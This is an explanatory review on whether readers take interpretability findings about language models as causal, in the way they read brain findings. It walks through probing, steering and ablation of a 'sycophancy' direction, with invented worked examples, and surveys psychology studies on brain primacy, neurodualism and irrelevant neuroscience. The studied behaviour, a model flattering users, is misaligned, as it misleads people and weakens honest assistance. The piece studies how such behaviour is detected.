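# Do people read the internal features of AI models as causes, as they do with brain findings?

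## What the question asks and what the findings look like

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Nobody writes those computations by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore search a trained network for internal patterns that accompany behaviours such as refusing a request or making up a fact.

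Findings about the human brain often reach the public in a similar form, as a link between something in the brain and something a person thinks or feels. When psychologists show educated lay people a correlation between brain structure and a little-known mental condition, they find it more plausible that the brain structure causes the condition than the reverse. It is an open question whether people read findings about AI models in a similar way.

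A typical finding, from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), concerns flattery. Researchers working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared the internal activity of two openly available language models when they flattered the user and when they did not. They used the difference to identify a pattern that is active when the model flatters. Anthropic used causal language, saying that such patterns "control" character traits, and compared them loosely to parts of the brain that "light up" with a person's moods. The technology press used softer wording that does not state a cause. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* described "patterns of neural activity tied to traits", and Science Focus' *How evil can AI be?* described "hidden signals" associated with traits. A newspaper reader may learn only that a certain pattern inside the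 chatbot is active when it flatters.

### Activations, features and ways of testing them

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets beginners look inside such models. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer.

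A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers associate with a concept. To find one for flattery, the Anthropic team had a program generate prompts that draw out flattering and non-flattering responses, recorded the activations for each and took the difference. The result is a direction, *v*. A probe measures how strongly *v* is present in new activations *a*, for instance by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product, *a · v*). Another common way to find a direction is to train a simple classifier on activations labelled "flattering" or "not flattering" and use its weights.

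Unlike a probe, steering changes the network while it is running. The researcher replaces *a* with *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. In ablation, the researcher removes the feature (if *v* has length one, by replacing *a* with *a* − (*a · v*)*v*) and checks whether the behaviour persists. When the Anthropic team steered models by adding the sycophancy direction, the models began to flatter. The company bases its causal claims on that result, not on the correlation.

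The difference between measuring and changing matters because a network can hold information that it never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to the same difference in neuroscience. Researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to tell what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

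### What could explain the link

If the reader knows only that the feature is active when the model flatters, the obvious explanation is that the feature causes the flattery. On this explanation, later layers respond to the flattery direction by making flattering words more likely.

The output could also cause the feature to activate. Within one run of the network, the computation goes only from input to output, but each run produces only one token. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, the software then appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Once the model has written "What a brilliant question", those words are part of its input and can activate the feature for the rest of the reply. This is a real possibility for any feature that researchers find by comparing finished responses. It is less of a worry for a reading taken before the reply begins, because the reply cannot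 have caused it. Anthropic reported that such readings predicted which trait the model would go on to show.

Even if a feature appears before the output, both could have a common cause. In the experiment with the early readings, the researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) from text that discouraged a trait to text that encouraged it. An instruction to flatter could activate the feature and, by a separate route through the network, produce the flattery. The common cause may also be inside the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, which would produce the same correlation.

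A feature can also appear related to flattery by chance, especially when researchers search many features and select the best results. If a researcher screens 10,000 features that have nothing to do with flattery, using a test that wrongly passes one in a thousand, about ten will pass, and people may hear only about the one with the strongest result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists spurious correlations of this sort among the known hazards of probing and recommends checking probes on new and different data. The selection of prompts can also mislead. A feature that separates gushing praise from bluntness on prompts written for that purpose may have little to do with mild flattery in ordinary conversation.

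These explanations can be true together. A hostile or needy prompt might activate a feature that produces half of the prompt's effect, while the rest occurs through other pathways.

### A worked example

A feature can correlate strongly with a behavior without affecting it. In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 1,000 prompts, half of them hostile. One feature is active on 90% of the hostile prompts and 10% of the others. The model is rude on 80% of the hostile prompts and 10% of the others. Its rudeness depends only on the kind of prompt, so within each kind, the model is equally likely to be rude whether or not the feature is active.

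| Feature | Kind of prompt | Prompts | Rude replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Hostile | 450 | 360 |
| Active | Other | 50 | 5 |
| Inactive | Hostile | 50 | 40 |
| Inactive | Other | 450 | 45 |

The model is rude 365 times out of 500 (73%) when the feature is active and 85 times out of 500 (17%) when it is inactive. A report that gave those two figures would be accurate, and most readers would probably find them impressive.

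Now the researcher switches the feature on for all 1,000 prompts. The hostile half still gets 400 rude replies and the other half still gets 50, so the overall rate is 45%, the same as before the intervention. Switching the feature off for every prompt also gives 45%. In the notation of causal inference, P(rude | feature active) is 0.73, but P(rude | *do*(feature active)) is 0.45, where *do* means that the researcher set the feature rather than just observed it.

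In a second invented network, rudeness depends only on the feature. The model is rude 73% of the time when the feature is active and 17% when it is not, and switching the feature on or off by hand gives the same rates. The newspaper figures are identical for the two networks, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the feature makes the model rude. Concluding that it does would be right for the second network and wrong for the first.

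Researchers can check for a common cause with less work than intervening takes by sorting the prompts by kind. Among the hostile prompts alone, the first network is rude 80% of the time whether or not the feature is active, so the correlation disappears after sorting. But this only works if someone has thought of hostility and recorded it. Intervention doesn't require guessing the common cause in advance, though steering and ablation have limits of their own. The ability to intervene is also the main practical difference from brain research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, single it out as what allows networks to be studied rigorously in a way that human brains cannot be.

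Real networks show something like the first pattern. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers sorted features by whether a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them. Altering features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Altering a smaller, shared set changed both, so a probe's reading is sometimes a good clue to a cause.

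The findings on flattery itself are mixed. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to train probes for sycophancy across the network and then steer along the resulting directions. According to the literature review in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), earlier researchers could detect sycophancy in every kind of activation they examined, but steering worked only in a small subset of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the middle layers. So in most of the places where a headline could truthfully have said "active when the model flatters", steering had no reliable effect.

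### Three questions in one

Whether people read features "as they read brain findings" is really three questions. Do readers treat a correlation between a feature and a model's behavior as causal? If they do, which do they take to be the cause? And does that choice have the same source as the preference for treating the brain as the cause?

Indirect evidence that readers infer causes comes from saliency maps, a different sort of explanation that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users gave causal meaning to highlighted regions that the model did not rely on. Interpretability papers complicate the question because they may make causal claims themselves. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers in the field and judged that two made explicit causal claims in their abstracts, eight made implicit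 ones and none confined itself to association. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one person did the coding, so the audit is weak evidence of how common such claims are. Still, someone who reads "this circuit computes" or "this feature controls" and comes away believing in a cause may have accepted the paper's claim rather than inferred a cause from a correlation.

Answers about causal direction are harder to interpret for networks than for brains. Within a single run, activations come before the output, so a respondent who says "the feature causes the flattery" may be applying a correct, if rough, idea of how computer programs work. It is also unclear what the reverse answer would be. It could be that flattering words already in the text activate the feature, or that the model has a flattering character, of which the feature is only a sign. The second is closer to "the mind causes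 the brain", but it requires the respondent to credit the model with something like a character. A questionnaire that offered only one of these reverse answers could make the preference for the feature as the cause look stronger than it is.

Carry-over is a hypothesis about the source of causal reading. It holds that whatever leads people to put the brain first also leads them to read a network's features as causes without causal evidence. Causal reading alone would not show this, because it could have many other sources. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological studies in which people prefer explanations that contain a causal mechanism, and that preference is not specific to brains. Someone who hears that late coffee is associated with bad sleep will likely conclude that the coffee causes it. If the same person concludes that a feature causes rudeness, the same habit may be at work, and beliefs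 about minds and brains may not be involved.

A convincing test would need comparisons. Researchers could show the same people the same correlation under several descriptions: between a brain feature and a mental condition, between a network feature and a model's replies, and between parts of a machine that nobody thinks of as a brain, such as an engine whose hidden sensor gives a certain reading when the engine rattles. If people favoured the inner part as the cause equally in every case, a general habit would be enough to explain the results. If the people who most favoured the brain feature also most favoured the network feature, even after accounting for how they judged the engine, that would support the idea that people carry over their reading of brain findings to AI models. The support would be stronger if removing the word "neural" and the comparison to brain regions weakened the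 effect.

### Whether anyone has run the direct test

A limited search of computer-science preprints found no experiment that shows people a correlation between a network's feature and its output, asks them which causes the other, and compares their answers with their judgements about brains. The search did not cover psychology databases, so such an experiment may exist there.

The closest study to this question is *From Attribution to Action*, an interview study by Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026). Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigated errors made by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They first saw a ranking of internal components by their contribution to the model's answer, then got controls for steering those components. Labarta and colleagues classed the reasoning of all eight before they could steer as correlational. Once they could steer, all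 eight completed at least one causal test, and five volunteered limits on what they could conclude from it.

The study does not quite show that experts avoid jumping to causes. During the opening phase, one participant guessed that an error was "probably because the text was recognized", before having any way to test this. The ranking also came from a score of how sensitive the answer was to each component, which is more than a correlation. Steering always came second, so practice may explain some of the change.

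Most studies with non-experts have not asked whether they read a model's internal features as causes. Lincroft and colleagues gave 61 non-experts one of two teaching tools, then tested their knowledge of how language models generate text, not how they interpreted a correlation. A workshop the team held beforehand is more suggestive. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used a technique that displays a model's activations as words. When the team asked what they would want from a tool, several described, without prompting, a way to check whether the model uses what the display shows. So people without a technical background can notice that a model may not use the information found inside it, at least after a tutorial on the method.

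*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports a study in which 80 people tried to identify which parts of a model's written reasoning had a causal effect on its later steps. None got more than half of the questions right, and neither a technical education nor frequent use of AI made a difference. The participants read the model's prose, not measurements of its activations, so their errors are evidence that people misjudge causes in AI systems, but not that they favour internal causes.

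## One scatter plot in three settings: how educated readers assign causes to brain findings

Two online surveys by overlapping teams in Switzerland and Germany found that people reading about an unfamiliar condition favor the brain as the cause. In the larger survey, *Matter over mind* (2020), Carmon, Bammel and colleagues showed 738 people the same made-up data under three sets of labels and asked how plausible each causal direction was.

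The unfamiliar condition was body integrity dysphoria. People with it suffer because their body is not disabled, and most often want a healthy limb amputated. The World Health Organization first listed it as a mental disorder in ICD-11, the current edition of its classification of diseases. Specialists disagree about the cause. Some regard it as a disease of one part of the brain and call it xenomelia (Greek for "foreign limb"), while others have attributed it to the influence of the internet.

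### The experiment

Carmon and colleagues recruited three separate groups through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All participants were current or former students in higher education, and their average age was about 23. The researchers left out anyone who had the condition in question, played the piano professionally or skipped the causal questions.

Everyone saw the same scatter plot next to the same picture of a brain, with the temporoparietal junction (towards the back on each side) coloured in. One group read that the plot related the size of a brain lesion to language comprehension in people with receptive aphasia, a loss of understanding that can follow a stroke. Another group read that it related grey matter density to the skill of professional pianists, and a third that it related the surface area of the coloured region to how far people with body integrity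 dysphoria felt that their body was their own.

Participants then used separate scales from 0 to 100 to rate two statements, one with the brain as the cause and one with the mind or behaviour as the cause. The researchers randomised the order of the questions. They also randomised which variable went on the horizontal axis, because readers tend to expect the cause there.

The researchers registered three predictions in advance, and all three held. They expected readers to favour the brain as the cause of aphasia, because a stroke comes before the language problem. They expected the reverse for pianists, who practise for years before playing professionally. For body integrity dysphoria, they thought nothing in the material justified either direction but still expected readers to favour the brain.

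| Setting | People | Which cause readers favoured | Effect size (r) | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia after stroke | 249 | Brain | 0.79 | −0.22 |
| Body integrity dysphoria | 244 | Brain | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Professional pianists | 245 | Mind or behaviour | −0.36 | −0.04 |

The effect sizes (r) measure the gap between each person's two ratings, not the correlation in the scatter plot. They come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts one rating from the other, ranks the differences by size and compares the rank totals for the positive and negative differences. Under the usual formula (the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of people), r cannot exceed about 0.87 in groups of this size. The reported values imply that differences favouring the brain made up roughly 96% of the total rank for aphasia, 83% for body integrity dysphoria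 and 29% for the pianists. So the dysphoria readers were more divided than the aphasia readers, but they still strongly favoured the brain.

This preference for the brain as the cause, given the same data, is called brain primacy. Brugger, Kurthen and colleagues (2018) had found it for the same condition in an earlier survey, *Grey matter or social matters?* They showed 631 European students and graduates a real scatter plot from a brain-imaging study of 13 men with xenomelia. The stronger a man's desire for amputation, the smaller one area of his parietal cortex was. Readers again found the brain the more plausible cause, with an effect of about 0.48 on the same scale.

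The statements in that survey were cautious. One was "Changes in the brain may produce changes in the acceptance of one's limbs", and the other reversed the two. Readers could reasonably agree with either, since a correlation leaves both possible, but this doesn't explain why they found the brain-first statement so much more plausible. People from medicine, psychology or neuroscience rated that statement about as highly as everyone else did, but rated the reverse statement somewhat higher than others did.

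### Why the dots cannot decide

A scatter plot of two variables contains no information about which one is the cause, unless the reader assumes something more about how the two are related. Let X be the surface area of the brain region and Y the feeling of owning one's body. Probability theory allows the same pattern of dots to be built up in either order:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

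In the first version, the brain area comes first and the feeling depends on it, and in the second the order is reversed. Both versions produce the same scatter plot, and a common cause could produce it too.

Bayes' rule shows what a careful reader should do with such a plot. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, review research on how people form beliefs about causes and give the general rule: the probability of a causal model after seeing data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that model. For two rival directions, this becomes

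P(brain first | dots) / P(mind first | dots) = [P(dots | brain first) / P(dots | mind first)] × [P(brain first) / P(mind first)]

If both directions predict the dots equally well, the ratio in the first bracket is 1. A reader who thought the brain was three times as likely to be the cause before seeing the plot should still think so afterwards.

Because the plot could not favour either causal direction, Carmon and colleagues took any preference to reflect what readers already believed. Favouring the brain as the cause is therefore not a statistical error in itself. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether the reader already had good grounds for the belief. The researchers' view seems to have softened between versions. They call all the readers' causal judgements unjustified in the 2020 text, but in the journal version (Carmon, Bammel and colleagues, 2021) they accept that reading the plot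 in one causal direction may be justified for aphasia and piano playing, and criticise it only for body integrity dysphoria.

### What the pianists add

Readers favoured the brain as the cause in the other two settings, but those shown the pianist setting favoured the behaviour, even though they saw the same dots and the same coloured brain. So readers stop favouring the brain when they know a history in which the behaviour came first. Most people know that pianists practise for years, and many have heard that practice changes the brain.

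Other research also suggests that people rely on timing. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, people often struggle to work out causes from observation alone. In one experiment they review, participants watched a three-variable system for 50 trials and then did no better than chance at picking its causal structure from five options. People tend to do better when they know the order of events, have strong expectations about the subject or can intervene. In another experiment, participants who could freely intervene chose the correct one of two structures 87% of the time. Carmon's readers could not intervene and the plot had no time axis, so they had to supply the order of events from memory.

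Timing is a useful clue, but it does not prove a cause. In Quillette's *The Other Crisis in Psychology* (2019), the psychologist April Bleske-Rechek uses an example from Steven Pinker, in which an alarm set for 6:00 always rings before one set for 6:15 but does not make the second one ring. The pianists' brain difference might also have come before the practice, since children with a certain kind of brain might find the piano easier and be more likely to keep playing. The pianist effect may have been the weakest of the three because some readers had this in mind, or because a general tendency to see the brain as the cause partly offset what readers knew about practice. The data cannot separate these explanations.

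The three settings differed in more than their history. The brain measure for aphasia was lesion volume, and it is hard to imagine how poor comprehension could cause a lesion. Grey matter density and surface area do not imply damage in the same way. A cleaner test would keep the condition and the measure fixed and vary only the history, for example by telling half the readers that the desire for amputation began years before the brain difference appeared. The researchers predicted the reversal in advance, which makes their explanation more credible, but they did not separate the effect of history from the effects of the other differences between the settings.

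Most people who read that a feature is active when a chatbot flatters have no such history to draw on, so in this respect they are more like the dysphoria readers than the pianist readers. But a news story can briefly supply a history, for instance by mentioning that researchers measured the feature before the reply began. If timing affects how people interpret findings about networks as it seems to for brains, that detail should make readers more likely to see the feature as the cause, and in this case they would have some reason to.

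### Rating both directions as plausible

If readers thought only one direction could be true, those who rated the brain highly as a cause should have rated the mind low. The two ratings would then be strongly negatively correlated, with a correlation close to −1 if people traded one off exactly against the other. The correlation was close to zero for dysphoria and the pianists. Even for aphasia, where it was statistically significant, one rating accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.22 squared).

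This suggests that people do not treat the two directions as mutually exclusive. Someone who found it very plausible that the brain causes the dysphoria was about as likely as anyone else to find the reverse plausible. Both could be true, since years of preoccupation with a limb might change the brain, and the changed brain might then strengthen the preoccupation.

The near-zero correlations could still hide a moderate trade-off, because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, which pushes the correlation upwards.

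Brain primacy is a difference in degree between two ratings, and many readers may have found both directions fairly plausible. If the researchers had made people choose one direction, the same opinions could have produced a large majority for the brain and made it seem that most people reject the alternative. A forced choice would cause the same problem with language models, where both directions can also be true at once.

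### Prior beliefs in other fields

People also read causes into correlations that have nothing to do with brains. *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research* (Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke, 2015) reports three experiments in which people read a short description of a study and chose which conclusions followed from it. Some of the studies were controlled experiments, which can support a causal conclusion, and others only measured two things. Participants drew causal conclusions equally often from both.

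One of the descriptions concerned self-esteem and school performance. In the experimental version, researchers gave some students messages to boost their self-esteem and gave others none. In the correlational version, they only measured self-esteem and performance. Bleske-Rechek reports in Quillette that readers of the two versions were equally likely to conclude that self-esteem leads to academic success, and that more educated readers of the correlational version were no less likely to conclude this than less educated ones.

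Readers also preferred one causal direction. Dolan (2026), in *Correlation vs causation*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that they were much less likely to conclude that good grades raise self-esteem than that self-esteem raises grades. Yet according to Bleske-Rechek, the research suggests that if either causes the other, academic success comes first. So people can have a strong and possibly mistaken preference about causal direction when no brain is involved.

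Bleske-Rechek and colleagues found that people drew causal conclusions more often when these matched common intuitions, and intuitions differ from one topic to the next. Reading self-esteem as a cause of grades fits a general habit of taking what is inside a person to cause what shows on the outside. A similar habit could explain why people would treat the brain, or a network's feature, as the cause. But in the same research, many people who read that boys who played more video games were more aggressive concluded that the games caused the aggression, which puts the cause outside the person.

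Prior beliefs also affect how strong a causal link people see in a chart. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) first asked 92 people to rate 56 pairs of things, without seeing any data, on how much an increase in one would cause an increase in the other. On a five-point scale, 86 of the 92 gave ice cream sales and shark attacks the lowest score, and 85 gave alcohol and liver disease one of the two highest.

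The researchers then showed 229 other people charts of the same pairs, with made-up data that ranged from no association to a nearly perfect one. Each extra point of prior belief went with about half a point more perceived causation, even when the chart showed no association. Going from no association to the strongest one also added about 1.3 points for pairs that people had thought unrelated and 1.0 for pairs they already considered causal. However, the researchers asked about causation in only one direction, so the experiment cannot show how people choose between the two directions.

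A later study by some of the same researchers suggests when people start looking for other explanations. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) showed scatter plots that could be read as either a trend or a set of clusters to 60 people online and 10 in person. When the pattern fitted what participants believed about the variables, they tended to accept it and add supporting detail from their own knowledge. When it did not fit, they were more likely to suggest a hidden third variable or a problem with the data. The study was small and mostly qualitative, but it suggests that readers who already find it natural that the brain causes a mental condition may be less likely to look for other explanations of a brain finding.

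### Is brain primacy a default?

Both surveys used body integrity dysphoria, so they are good evidence that educated readers take the brain difference to be the cause of that condition. They are much weaker evidence that readers do this by default for any unfamiliar condition, when they know nothing that favours either direction. Wanting to lose a healthy limb may seem so strange that people assume something must be wrong with the brain. They might react differently to an unfamiliar kind of homesickness or an unusual talent. Carmon and colleagues also warn against applying the result to well-known disorders.

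The name may have added to the effect. Carmon and colleagues used the term xenomelia, which sounds like a diagnosis even to someone new to it. In *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008) asked 52 students to rate conditions under either a medical or an everyday name, such as "erectile dysfunction disorder" or "impotence". When a condition's medical name was recent, using it raised the average seriousness rating from 3.8 to 5.0 out of ten, and students also considered the condition more typical of a disease. Seeing a condition as a disease could make damage easier to imagine, though it is not the same as blaming the brain. Repeating the xenomelia survey with a plain description in place of the name would show how much the label matters.

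A bigger gap is that neither survey compared the brain with another physical measure, for example by relabelling the same dots to relate the desire for amputation to a hormone level, so the preference may be for physical causes in general. Wang and colleagues' 56 pairs included a more basic comparison, "Variable A" and "Variable B", for which people's answers were spread widely across the scale. Carmon's design had no such comparison. This matters for AI models because an explanation specific to brains, such as neurodualism (the belief that mind and brain are distinct and that the brain affects the mind more than the reverse), would apply to a network only if people thought of the network as something like a brain. A general preference for physical or measurable causes would apply more easily.

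Carmon and colleagues also gave readers no way to say that a third factor might explain the correlation. For instance, a childhood injury could affect both the brain and a person's feelings about a limb. Readers who believed this could have rated both causal directions low, but so could readers who thought the correlation was due to chance.

The choice of answers can make a large difference to what people appear to believe. In *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology*, Stevens, Witkow and Isbell put a question about mood and social media use in an exam that 124 students took. The correct answer, which 63% chose, was that a causal relationship could exist in either direction. Only 6% picked a single direction, while 31% answered that no causal relationship was possible. These students had just been taught about correlation and were trying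 to get a good grade, so the figures are weak evidence of how people read the news. But they show that people can accept that causation could run in either direction when the question offers that answer.

Carmon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask participants for their reasons. The same rating could come from a belief about how minds depend on brains, a half-remembered article about brain scans, or the picture of a brain next to the plot, which had no counterpart for the mind. It could also come from the wording of the material. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read "X is associated with Y" tend to infer that Y causes X, but that those who read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" tend to infer that X causes Y. If the first result holds for statements about language models, a reader told that "this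 feature is associated with flattery" would lean towards flattery as the cause, and a reader told that "flattery is associated with this feature" would lean towards the feature. An experiment on how people read such findings would need to use both versions.

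## Imagined changes to brain and mind, and why people give the brain priority

The readers in Carmon and colleagues' survey favoured the brain as the cause of an unfamiliar condition, but the researchers did not ask them why. One possible reason is neurodualism, the belief that the brain affects the mind more than the mind affects the brain. Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian (*Neurodualism*, 2021) looked for this belief in five studies, four with lay people and one with licensed psychotherapists. Participants read about a change to someone's brain or mind, without seeing any data, and judged what else would change.

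### Three questions about change

For *Causal asymmetry in intuitive theories of minds and brains*, Valtonen, Cimpian and Ahn (2019) registered their questions for psychotherapists before collecting any data. They aimed to recruit about 170 therapists, to match the size of their earlier studies with lay people.

In one task, participants estimated how often a change in a person's brain comes with a change in their mind, and the reverse. Lay people thought brain changes come with mind changes more often than mind changes come with brain changes. According to Mad in America's *How the Mind-Brain Problem Influences our View of Therapy and Psychiatry*, they thought mental events come with brain events only about half the time.

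These answers do not fit the usual scientific view, on which every mental change involves a change in the brain. Someone who held that view would say that mind changes always come with brain changes. They could give a lower figure for the reverse, since the brain also adjusts breathing and body temperature without the person noticing. So the scientific view leads to the opposite asymmetry. The definition of conditional probability shows how far apart the two views are:

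P(mind changes | brain changes) / P(brain changes | mind changes) = P(mind changes) / P(brain changes)

Suppose a participant says that 80% of brain changes come with a mental change, and that 50% of mental changes come with a brain change (both figures are invented). Those answers imply that minds change 1.6 times as often as brains. If every mental change involves a brain change, the ratio cannot be higher than 1.

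Some participants may have given these answers without having a theory in mind. "A change in the brain" suggests a stroke or a tumour, while a change of mind can be as small as ordering soup instead of salad. Anyone who pictured those examples would answer the same way.

Another task fixed the size of the change. Participants imagined that future scientists could alter exactly 25% of a person's brain and said how much the person's mind would change, then did the same with brain and mind swapped. Lay people expected changing the brain to affect the mind more than the reverse. Fixing the percentage makes it harder to compare a major brain change, such as a stroke, with a minor mental one, such as deciding what to have for lunch, although nobody knows what 25% of a mind would be.

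In the remaining task, each therapist read everyday stories about four people, two with depression and two with anxiety. In each pair, one person saw a therapist for 12 months and the other took medication. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the treatment had changed the person's mental processes and their brain processes. The researchers decided in advance to count the ratings as asymmetric if therapy was rated as changing the mind more than the brain, and medication as changing the two more equally. Lay people had already shown this pattern when rating similar stories.

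However, the pattern can arise without any belief that the brain is the more powerful cause. According to the registered plan, lay people think mental processes are easier to change than brain processes. Suppose a participant gives each treatment 70 points for its direct effect (therapy on the mind, medication on the brain) and 40 for its indirect effect. They then add 15 points to each effect on the mind, because they think minds change easily, and subtract 15 from each effect on the brain. Therapy gets 85 for the mind and 25 for the brain, and medication gets 55 for both. This is the pattern the researchers were looking for, but it comes from thinking that the mind is easier to change. A study of AI would have the same ambiguity. A reader might rate a feature's effect on a chatbot's replies highly because they think the feature is a powerful cause, or only because they think the replies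 are easy to change, for example by rewording a prompt.

The psychotherapists showed the asymmetry on two of the three tasks, and more weakly than lay people did. They were also more reluctant to believe that medication affects the mind, and more willing to believe that therapy changes both mind and brain. Mad in America points out that psychotherapists in a sense compete with psychiatric drugs, which may have influenced their answers. So the study is only modest evidence that professional training weakens the belief.

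### Why an imagined alteration differs from a correlation

A participant who imagines scientists altering a brain already knows what changed first and only has to judge how far the effect spreads, whereas a reader of a scatter plot has to work out which variable came first or whether a third factor produced both. Valtonen and Cimpian (2019), in *The Mind and the Brain Are Equal, but One Is More Equal*, accordingly described their result as a belief about "intervening on the brain". In the notation of causal inference, they compared how much people expect the mind to change under *do*(brain changed) with how much they expect the brain to change under *do*(mind changed). Participants can answer the "how often" question, however, without imagining that anyone intervened.

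People can believe, without contradiction, that brain interventions are powerful and that the mind or behaviour came first in a particular case. Most people know that a general anaesthetic switches off consciousness by acting on the brain. Yet readers in Carmon's study favoured the behaviour as the cause when the scatter plot concerned professional pianists.

Beliefs about interventions could still affect how people read a correlation. Someone who thinks the brain has larger effects may start out favouring it as the cause. This inference is not safe, because the cause with the larger effect is not always the more common one. A falling tree does more damage to a car than a shopping trolley does, but a dent in a supermarket car park is more likely to come from a trolley. Neither team asked the same people both kinds of question, so we don't know whether people who expect larger effects from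 altering a brain also favour the brain in a scatter plot.

For a language model, researchers can check the answers to some of these questions. If the software always picks the most likely next token, an unchanged network gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so a different reply means that something inside the network has changed. Many internal changes, however, leave the reply as it was. This pattern is the opposite of the one lay people gave for minds and brains. Researchers could test whether people make the same error about networks by asking how often a change inside a chatbot comes with a change in its replies, and how often a change in its replies comes with a change inside. Even if the answers closely matched those for minds and brains, the two errors might have different sources, because a reply is not a mind.

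### A belief learned from talk about brains

Valtonen and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from a conflict between two common ideas. Many people see the mind as separate from the brain. In 2009 surveys that Mad in America cites, over 60% of Belgian and Scottish participants said the mind was not fundamentally physical. People also hear from scientists and journalists that the brain produces thoughts and moods. *Common Sense Beliefs about the Central Self, Moral Character, and the Brain* describes media accounts of "brains doing things that minds were supposed to do". Valtonen and colleagues propose that people reconcile the two ideas by keeping mind and brain separate but giving the brain more influence.

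In support of this, they found that the asymmetry correlated only weakly with popular dualism, the simpler belief that mind and brain are different things that interact. So the asymmetry is probably more than ordinary dualism. It is less clear that people learned it from their culture, because measuring a belief does not show where it came from. A stronger test would compare people who have heard a lot about brain science with those who have heard little, or follow children as they learn about the brain.

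*Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (Maoz, Sita and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on whether briefly describing the brain as a separate agent acting on a person changes how people judge that person. Participants read about Jim, who had hit a man with his car and was charged with assault with intent to kill. All of them read that a brain area associated with aggression was unusually active in Jim. Some then read that his brain made him have aggressive feelings, and others that he simply had them. The researchers expected the first group to blame Jim less.

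Among the first 609 participants, the average guilt rating was 4.28 out of 7 with the brain wording and 4.56 without it. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,810 people, and it did not appear among 1,794 people who read a different story. One sentence is a poor substitute for years of reading about brains, and judging blame is different from judging the direction of causation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a phrase such as "the feature made the model do it" will change what readers think.

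### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

A larger body of research asks whether people find an explanation better when it mentions the brain. Deena Weisberg and colleagues started it in 2008 with a study that used short descriptions of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Participants read either a good explanation (people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view) or a bad one that only restated the finding. Some versions also attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuitry, a detail that experts judged to add nothing.

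Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the original study's results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Brain information raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts. The experts gave good explanations lower ratings when brain information was included.

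The effect has held up fairly well, although it is not large. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment five times with bad explanations. When they pooled their results with the original ones, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, describe the effects on lay people as typically small or moderate and say that objective understanding does not improve. The effects were stronger when people were asked how satisfied they were, or how well they felt they understood, than when they were asked how convincing the material was or what verdict a juror should reach.

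The effect also depends on the reader and the example. In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. In their classroom experiment, which used the curse of knowledge as its only example, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated the good explanation at 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. The example may partly explain the lower rating, since it produced a similar pattern among comparable people online. Across the 18 examples in the online study, ratings varied about as much between examples as between good and bad explanations. An AI experiment that used a single finding, such as one about flattery, could easily give a misleading result.

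Pictures of brains seem to add little to how convincing a text is. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image made people agree more with a news article about using brain scans as lie detectors. Michael and colleagues ran ten more experiments with 1,971 people and estimated the image's effect at 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original experiment. The article already contained neuroscience, so the text may have persuaded people before the picture could. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments with 385 students. According to *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, irrelevant neuroscience text improved the students' ratings of explanations, and adding an image had no further effect.

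This makes it less likely that the coloured brain beside Carmon's scatter plot caused the preference for the brain, but does not rule it out, because agreeing with an article is a different task from choosing a causal direction.

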